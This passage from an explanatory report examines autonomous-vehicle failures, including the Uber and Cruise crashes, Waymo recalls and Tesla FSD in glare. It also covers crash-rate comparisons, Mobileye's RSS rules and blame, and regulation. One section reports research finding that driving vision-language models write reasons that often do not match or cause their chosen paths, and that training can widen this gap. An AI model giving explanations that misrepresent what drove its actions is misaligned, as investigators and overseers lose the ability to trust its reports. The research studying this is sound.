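At 1.2 seconds before impact, the perceived state was close to the truth, but a different part of the design failed. When a situation required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, Uber's software treated it as an emergency and held back braking for one second. The delay was meant to give the system time to check that the hazard was real, or the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when it began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres.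 By the end of that second, even the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent the crash, so the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, as designed.

The car hit her at 63 km/h. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment it recognised the emergency would have cut its speed at the point of impact to about 28 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up pressure. The braking rule, which worked as written, therefore made the crash much worse.

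Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of redundancy, but it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone, and would probably have had time to react if she had been attentive. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its later software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

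### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then pulled forward about six metres with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause.

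Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The errors that led to the dragging came afterwards:

1. The software classified the collision as an impact to the car's side, when the front had hit her.
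2. It lost track of the pedestrian. Most of her body was outside the lidar's view. A camera on the left could see her lower legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.
3. It misjudged the car's own position, and did not register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports the details of the legs and the lane. Together, these errors triggered a rule that moved the car to the kerb for safety. That would be sensible after a minor side collision in a middle lane, since it clears the road. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the car could instead have made an emergency stop where it was.

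Better perception would have prevented the dragging, but so would a more cautious rule. The software tracked a pedestrian directly ahead until the collision, and then she was missing from the perceived state. A rule like PURSS, which allows only actions that are safe in every state that is possible given the perception system's output, would have kept the car still if those states had included one with a person under the car. Such a rule would leave some cars blocking a lane after minor collisions, but that is much less harmful than dragging someone.

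The public account has limits. Koopman (2024), whose analysis is based on the two reports, notes that Exponent's is redacted. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report leaves out GM's internal discussions. Smith's points matter more for judging how the companies behaved than for establishing the sequence of software errors.

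### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls are more varied, partly because it operates thousands of driverless cars. Waymo writes the recall reports it files with NHTSA, so the causes in the table come mostly from the company.

| Recall | Cars | What went wrong | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole | Perception detected the pole but misjudged how much damage it could do |
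| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit chains and gates | Probably perception |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars passed stopped school buses | The priority between two rules, after a change to prediction |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars could drive into floodwater | The response to a hazard the car had detected |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Perception, priorities, or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars drove in closed freeway lanes | Not yet clear |
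| November 2026 | 4,488 | A car moved off after an officer had stopped it | The car apparently did not retain the instruction |

In May 2024, an empty car hit a utility pole while pulling over in Phoenix. The software scored each object by how much damage hitting it would cause. It located the pole correctly but scored it too low, which was an error of interpretation. The map also had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. In the chain and gate cases, there were 16 minor collisions. Thin chains are hard for sensors to detect, so perception probably failed in at least some of them.

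#### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children and stay stopped until its lights are off and its stop arm is folded in. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that one car had come from a side street and driven past the front of a bus.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem with school buses to a feature that keeps Waymo's cars out of the way of priority vehicles. The problem began when an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict what others intend to do. The software then sometimes concluded that a waiting Waymo car was blocking the bus and should move. Perception had recognised the bus, and each rule was reasonable on its own, but the car gave priority to the wrong one. In a rulebook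 like nuTonomy's, engineers would fix this by ranking "stay stopped for a school bus" above "don't block priority vehicles", and Waymo's update did much the same. The company reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hit.

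In this case, the rule relied on a person's answer, which was wrong. The car could have stayed stopped until its own sensors showed that the lights were off, but it would then block traffic whenever perception mistook an ordinary bus for a school bus. In November 2026, NHTSA began checking whether the update had worked, because most reported incidents came after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Either the update was incomplete or many of the violations had other causes, such as remote assistants' mistakes.

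#### Floods and police officers

A rule can also fail when perception works. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads. Stopping for every large puddle would also be dangerous on such a road, and depth is hard to judge from the surface, so the right response depends on how well perception can tell shallow water from deep. Waymo's interim fix narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood.

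The hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the officer was temporarily hidden.

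Like Uber's software, the Waymo car seems to have lost information it had already perceived. RSS conditions use current positions and speeds, which are enough for following another car. But an officer's instruction to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight, so a rule about such instructions works only if the perceived state stores them until something cancels them.

#### Freeway construction zones

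In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways. On 18 May, seven more entered construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones that closed a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these events to the cars wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". It does not give the number of cars that had each problem.

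Waymo's update improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is the kind of caution PURSS recommends, because the car responds before the detection is certain. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. AutoSpies counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a fix. It described the circumstances as unusual. That is plausible for each event, but temporary road layouts vary so much that cars will often meet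 unusual ones.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, relies on cameras alone. When the company began removing radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view was too poor and warn the driver. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA began investigating whether FSD can handle conditions such as sun glare.

By March 2026, NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. In other crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

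The warning is a safety rule that alerts the driver when the view is poor. Its input comes from the same cameras that glare has impaired, so glare can keep the system from detecting both the vehicle ahead and the need for a warning. A separate sensor that works in glare, such as radar, might have avoided this. Tesla estimated that a newer version of its detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes, which suggests that better monitoring alone would not have prevented the other six.

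NHTSA has not found a defect but has moved to a more detailed analysis, which NHTSA (2026) estimates covers 3,203,754 vehicles. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying the crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher. Tesla also said in 2025 that a new way of processing camera signals eliminates the problem with glare, but NHTSA did not know which cars had the new processing.

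Drivers are supposed to catch what the software misses, but some do not. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* cites an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

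### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers'

The recalls show that Waymo's cars make mistakes most drivers would avoid, but the cars still seem to crash less often than people do. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which reports on a study covering San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

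Researchers examined 1,692 federal crash records of highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They kept crashes that a person would typically report to the police and compared rates per mile with those of human drivers in the same areas and years. Only Waymo had published its mileage, so the study gives no rates for other companies. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to Carrier Management (2026), and the human data covered about 222 billion miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

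| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers' |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| In Phoenix | 76% lower |
| In Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| In San Francisco | 35% lower |
| In Austin | 4% higher, from a small sample |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Crashes involving one vehicle | 85% lower |
| Waymo's car hits another from behind | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle hits Waymo's car from behind | 40% lower |

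The lower overall crash rate is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If 64 crashes is an ordinary random count, the true rate is probably between 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles, 60% to 76% below the human rate.

Waymo's own peer-reviewed analysis of its first 56.7 million driverless miles found 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The two studies reach similar results, which makes it less likely that Waymo chose a flattering benchmark. But they largely cover the same miles, so they are not independent samples of how the cars drive.

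Comparing drivers by area and year does not account for differences in weather, time of day or type of road. The human average includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, so a rate below it does not show that the cars are safer than an attentive, sober person. Fifty million miles is also too few to compare deaths. At 30 miles per hour, driving that far takes about 1.7 million hours, in which human drivers would have one or two fatal crashes at the rate Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used.

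The data end in December 2024, before the software release that led to the school-bus recall and before the freeway incidents of 2026. The comparison will be hard to update with the current method, because the researchers had to read and code each crash description. *Rise of the machines*, the paper on which the IIHS announcement was based, calls this unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Why the averages cannot isolate the safety layer

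A low crash rate does not show how much of the safety comes from the rules. If a planner would cause 1.42 crashes per million miles on its own and a safety layer prevents a tenth of them, the car has 1.28 crashes per million miles. A planner that would cause 12.8 crashes per million miles would have the same final rate if its safety layer prevented nine-tenths of them. The IIHS figures also include the effects of Waymo's sensors, its choice of roads and its remote assistants.

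The 91% reduction in hitting other vehicles from behind is the figure most relevant to the RSS safe-distance rule. It is consistent with cars keeping a safe gap, but a good planner with good perception could achieve it without a separate rule. The 40% reduction in being hit from behind is more informative about false alarms, because other drivers should hit Waymo's cars more often if the safety layer often braked hard for objects that weren't there.

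Crash rates also leave out violations that don't cause a collision. Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour behind its school-bus recall or from the closed-lane events, so none of those violations would count in a comparison like the IIHS one. The average also covers three and a half years of changing software, while the faulty school-bus release was in use for only a few months. Even a fault that does cause crashes can go undetected in the total. One extra crash every ten million miles would have added five to Waymo's 64, which is well within the variation expected by chance, even if all five involved a child.

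## Do readable rules let outsiders understand what the car did?

Readable rules let outsiders understand only part of what the car did. With the rule, its settings and the car's log, an outsider can work out why the safety layer braked or didn't. But they can't tell from these whether the recorded gap was the true one, or why the network reported that gap.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call RSS "white-box" and "interpretable". They argue that if a self-driving car kills someone, people need to know why. According to CTech's *Mobileye's Mathematical Approach is the Key to the Autonomous Vehicle Revolution*, Shalev-Shwartz later said that the public would want to know how a car makes decisions and which rules it follows, and that deep learning could not yet provide that information. Intel (2019), Mobileye's parent company, added that explicit, numerical rules help investigators work out who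 complied with them.

### What a reader can check

Suppose the car in front of a self-driving car brakes hard, and the self-driving car hits it. In the log, both cars were travelling at 25 metres per second, 64 metres apart, just before the braking. Footage from a roadside camera shows that the gap was actually 58 metres. With the running example's settings, the safe distance is 61.6 metres.

| Question | What could answer it |
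|---|---|
| Did the rule require braking, given the log? | The formula and its settings: 64 metres is enough, so it did not |
| Were the settings reasonable? | Public debate, if the company publishes them |
| Was the gap really 64 metres? | Evidence from outside the perceived state |
| Why did the network report 64 metres? | Neither the rule nor the log |
| Why was the car following at that distance? | The planner, since the rule only allowed it |

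Outsiders can very reliably work out what a readable rule would have required for a given distance. Anyone can put 58 metres into the formula and find that the rule would have required braking. Engineers can also change a neural network's input and record its output, but the result for one image is weak evidence about the result for the next.

### Four premises

The argument that a rule layer makes a car understandable depends on four premises:

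1. After a crash, people need to know why the car acted as it did.
2. A person can read a rule and work out what it requires in a given situation.
3. The rule determined what the car did.
4. The rule's inputs matched the road.

Outsiders can understand a single RSS distance, but the car's behavior becomes harder to follow as the rules multiply. nuTonomy's engineers expected to need about 200 rules for one city or state, and Waymo's school-bus failures came from the order of two rules that were each sensible on their own. Outsiders also need the company to release the rules, and Waymo has not said which limits in its validation layer are fixed code.

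Readable rules help outsiders understand what the car did only when the safety layer intervenes. In SafetyNet's road tests, the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. For the rest, outsiders could tell from a log that the neural planner's path had passed the checks, but not why the planner chose it.

The fourth premise is the weakest. If the perception system misses a pedestrian and the car hits them, the log will correctly record that no rule required braking, but this does little to explain the crash.

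Finding the faulty part is useful even if nobody knows why it failed. Mobileye points out that perception errors are matters of fact. Two people will agree on whether there was a car ahead, though they may disagree on whether the self-driving car should have yielded to it. If the camera image plainly shows a car that the perception system missed, engineers know which part to fix. In the Uber case, the log of the network's changing classifications led to a specific repair that did not require knowing why the classifications changed.

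This reply works best when each part has a stated limit, as with a perception contract. In the example, perception overestimated the gap by about 10%. Perception would be at fault if the contract allowed a 5% error, and the safety layer would be at fault if it allowed 15%. Waymo's recall report on freeway construction zones doesn't establish which part was at fault, because it gives two causes joined by "and/or".

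Readable rules can also help before a crash, because they come with a list of assumptions. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, an online essay, proposes using simple, provable code to restrict what a neural driver can do, together with measured failure rates for the sensors. In a reply to the essay, Tom Dietterich objected that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the car would need a perfect estimate of its own ignorance. He suggested stating the assumptions openly and measuring progress by how far developers can shrink them. This offers less than a proof of safety, but it lets outsiders who can't inspect the network's reasoning ask for evidence on each assumption.

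### Assigning blame

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* extends the rules to responsibility for a crash:

1. Find the "blame time", the moment when the situation became dangerous.
2. Use the situation just before it to work out how each road user should have responded.
3. Assign responsibility to whoever did not respond that way.

Mobileye applied RSS to 37 types of crash, which cover about 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles in the United States, aiming to show that people would reach the same verdicts. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017) wrote that the company had not found a case where RSS conflicted with common sense.

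According to the published analysis, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) could assign blame differently than most people would. Suppose a car without priority is already entering a junction and can't stop in time. The car with priority must then brake, and if it doesn't, RSS may assign all the blame to it. Most people would also blame the driver who pulled out. Mobileye replies that RSS never clears its own car where a person would blame it. That is convincing when the self-driving car has priority, but if the self-driving car is the one that pulled out, the same definition could leave all the blame with the human driver.

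The verdict also depends on who measured the speeds. In the running example, the front car may brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. Suppose it slows from 25 to 17.5 metres per second in one second, which is within the limit. If the car behind mismeasures each speed by half a metre per second, as 25.5 and 17, its log shows braking of 8.5, and the front driver appears to have broken the rule. If perception never detected the other road user, the log would contain no blame time.

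Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, objects to letting companies make these judgements because they hold the data and have a motive to blame others, and no system of routine independent review exists. He describes a case in which two of a company's robotaxis hit the same vehicle behind a tow truck on the same trip. The company blamed the vehicle for being "improperly" positioned, but later issued a recall to fix the problem.

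Koopman also argues that avoiding blame is not the same as being safe. A robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly might have twice as many crashes as human drivers, nearly all legally the fault of the driver behind. People who prefer to count only at-fault crashes reply that a company should not be penalised for crashes it didn't cause, and that robotaxis record more information than ordinary cars. Koopman would publish both the total and at-fault figures, with transparent review of the at-fault one. RSS could help calculate the at-fault figure if reviewers first check the car's measurements.

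### What an investigator would need

Checking those measurements requires more than the log of the safety layer.

| Evidence | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Raw camera, radar and lidar recordings | Whether the sensors picked up something that the perceived state left out |
| The perceived state at each moment | What information the rule received |
| Software version and rule settings | Whether the rule gives the same answer when someone reruns it |
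| Commands from the planner and safety layer, and what reached the brakes | Which part decided what the car did |
| Messages to and from remote staff | Whether a person's answer changed the car's behaviour |
| Other vehicles' recorders, roadside cameras and marks on the road | True positions and speeds |

The car's raw recordings are most useful when the network missed an object, because a person can check the image without relying on the network's interpretation. When the sensors failed, for example because of glare, evidence from outside the car matters most.

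Raw sensor data takes up a lot of storage, so a car might keep it only for a short period around a crash. If the car's own software decides when a crash has happened, a collision that it misses might leave no raw recording. Cruise's car registered its collision with the pedestrian as the wrong kind, so the software can make mistakes about collisions.

### Does RSS protect manufacturers?

Mobileye's critics suspected early on that a formula for blame would mainly serve companies that wanted to avoid paying for crashes. Statements from Intel and Mobileye encouraged this suspicion. Intel announced RSS as a way to ensure that a car does not cause accidents "for which it can be blamed". Shashua later said that manufacturers would be unlikely to survive if every accident raised the question of who was at fault. The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018) interpreted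 his phrase for this concern, "economic stability", as code for not being sued.

Shashua had already called the charge a misunderstanding in 2017. He wrote that RSS follows human judgement, which includes avoiding accidents, not merely blame. The car brakes for a vehicle that blocks the junction, and it may cross a solid line to escape a collision. It may not cause a second, supposedly milder crash to avoid the first, because it could misjudge the severity, for example by missing a baby in the back seat. He added that if society wanted to allow this, Mobileye could change the model so that whoever started the chain of events was responsible for all of it.

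His answer works for the rules, since a car designed only to avoid blame would not need to brake for someone else's mistake, but it does not address the settings. If a_maxbrake were 6 metres per second squared instead of 8, the required gap in the running example would shrink from 61.6 to 48.6 metres, and a human driver who braked at 7 would exceed the limit. A lower setting therefore lets the self-driving car follow more closely and shifts some of the blame to other people. Mobileye says that industry and standards bodies should choose the values together, probably with help from regulators. This would be a safeguard if the regulators were independent and the values public.

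Shashua also wrote that machines have "highly accurate information" about their surroundings. This assumption favours the company whose machine made the record, so a court should not accept it without the kind of evidence listed above.

### Explanations in words

Some end-to-end driving models write a reason for each planned path, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". These reasons are easier to read than a formula, and they cover ordinary driving as well as interventions. But they are useful to an investigator only if they describe the real cause. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its path. A model's text could therefore improve its driving without showing an investigator why it chose a path.

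Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether a driving model's stated reason affects its planned path. They kept the camera images the same, replaced the model's reason with one that supported a different manoeuvre, and measured how far the planned path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by rewording the original reason. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

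| Model | Reason changed | Reason deleted | Cameras blanked | Path went the way the text said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.005 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 scenes |

Changing the reason moved the path at most about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. AutoVLA responded more to losing the text than to a change in the text's meaning. The researchers tested a fourth model, ORION, on other scenes, and it hardly responded to text that called for a different action.

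The last column covers scenes where the text described a move to the left or right. AutoVLA's path usually matched the text, but the two Alpamayo models' paths matched no more often than chance. The measure may understate how often they match, because it only records which side the path ends on. If the text says "nudge left" while the road bends right, a correct path can still end on the right.

A more general objection to editing the text is that an explanation can be true without causing the path. A model might see a truck, steer around it and write "because of the truck", with the image causing both the steering and the sentence. Changing the sentence would then not affect the path, even though the sentence was true. To test this, Manalu and colleagues edited the images to remove the object the model had named, then ran the model again. The new text stopped mentioning the object, which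 is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from moving right to moving left, while its path stayed about the same.

Training can widen the gap between a driving model's written reasons and the path it chooses. Foutter and colleagues compared the model Alpamayo before and after a training stage that rewards better paths, using 200 scenes. The paths often improved even when the written reasons were no better or had become worse. They then trained a second network, Pinocchio, to check whether the description fits the scene, the reason follows from the description, and the manoeuvre and path follow from the reason. Rewarding a driving model for passing these checks made its text 18% more consistent than training for accurate paths alone did, and 4% more consistent than an existing method that rewards agreement between text and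 action. It also made the model more responsive to rare, artificially altered scenes. The researchers acknowledge that consistency is not enough, because a model can write a consistent explanation and still choose its path some other way.

The models also struggle to identify causes when asked directly. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affect the car. For example, a green light lets the car proceed, a pedestrian beside the crossing would matter only if they stepped out, and a car parked on the shoulder is irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered better did not plan more accurate paths. The answers come from diagrams drawn by a language model, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of them, so the benchmark's accuracy depends on that review.

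When a safety layer brakes because the reported gap is 58 metres and the required gap is 61.6, that comparison produced the command. Investigators can't assume the same link between a driving model's written reasons and its actions. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason in steps, warns that a model's path does not show that its stated reasoning caused the action. Investigators could still use written reasons as leads, for example when the text mentions a cyclist who is missing from the object list, but they would have to check them against the recordings.

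### What regulators and standards ask to see

Most of the rules for driverless cars ask for evidence about the whole vehicle and leave its design to the manufacturer.

| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | First published in 2020, voluntary | A safety case for the autonomous product |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024, voluntary | Safety evidence for AI components in road vehicles |
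| UN regulation on automated driving | Adopted on 24 June 2026 | Audited safety processes, credible tests, monitoring and data storage |
| China's mandatory standard | Approved, takes effect on 1 July 2027 | Safety equal to that of a qualified, attentive driver |
| US federal performance standards | In development | Not yet settled |

Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UL 4600 does not require a rule layer, but a developer who uses one can include its proof in the safety case. The safety case then also needs evidence that the proof's assumptions hold, including those about perception. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua similarly want each company to be transparent about the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

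ISO/PAS 8800 is the closest thing to a standard on learned perception, though a PAS (publicly available specification) is less settled than a full ISO standard. It covers requirements for AI components, the data developers use to train and test them, and monitoring after release. It leaves developers to decide how accurate a pedestrian detector has to be.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the usual safety standards fit driverless cars poorly because they carry over assumptions from vehicles that people supervise and concentrate on hazards engineers have identified in advance. A safety case with an incomplete list of hazards can have the same weakness.

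#### The UN regulation

The UN rules are the first global ones for fully automated driving and do not cover driver assistance. Manufacturers must provide "structured evidence" that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human, and the car must store safety-relevant data for oversight, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

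The UN forum adopted identical rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Reports differ on when the rules take effect. An official told AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, while WAM reported a date about a month after adoption. The two agreements may have different dates.

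The official accounts and press reports do not mention a required rule layer or a separate accuracy standard for perception. A manufacturer could therefore seek approval for an end-to-end driving model, and would have to show good perception through tests of the whole car. Passing a test in which a pedestrian steps into the road shows that perception and planning worked together in that case, but not how much margin for error either had. The storage requirement could help outsiders more if the stored data includes raw sensor recordings as well as the system's decisions.

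Koopman criticises "absence of unreasonable risk", the definition of safety in ISO 26262, because in practice it means not dangerous enough for a recall. He compares it with describing food as non-toxic rather than edible. The same complaint applies to the UN phrase, though the UN test is stricter because it requires matching a competent driver.

#### China and the United States

China's standard covers Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when asked. The car must monitor whether the driver can take over and, if the driver does not respond, carry out a manoeuvre that puts it in the safest possible state, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), a German-language report from China, explains that the standard also adds standardised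 test scenarios to the UN approach. These could make companies easier to compare. Neither report mentions a required rule layer or separate tests of perception.

In July 2026, the US regulator NHTSA warned that driverless cars were repeatedly getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. Later that month, it said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. An opinion piece on Streetsblog argues that regulators need evidence of safe behaviour rather than every line of code. It says the evidence should show that the car recognises situations outside its normal experience, takes a safe default action, and lets authorised people intervene. It also asks for a log of what remote helpers authorise and a plain-language account of how the cars behave around school buses, police officers and blocked lanes.

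These proposals would give the public readable rules without requiring any particular software. Manufacturers would also demonstrate what happens when the car's confidence drops. Regulators would need to add cases to those demonstrations where the network is confident but wrong.
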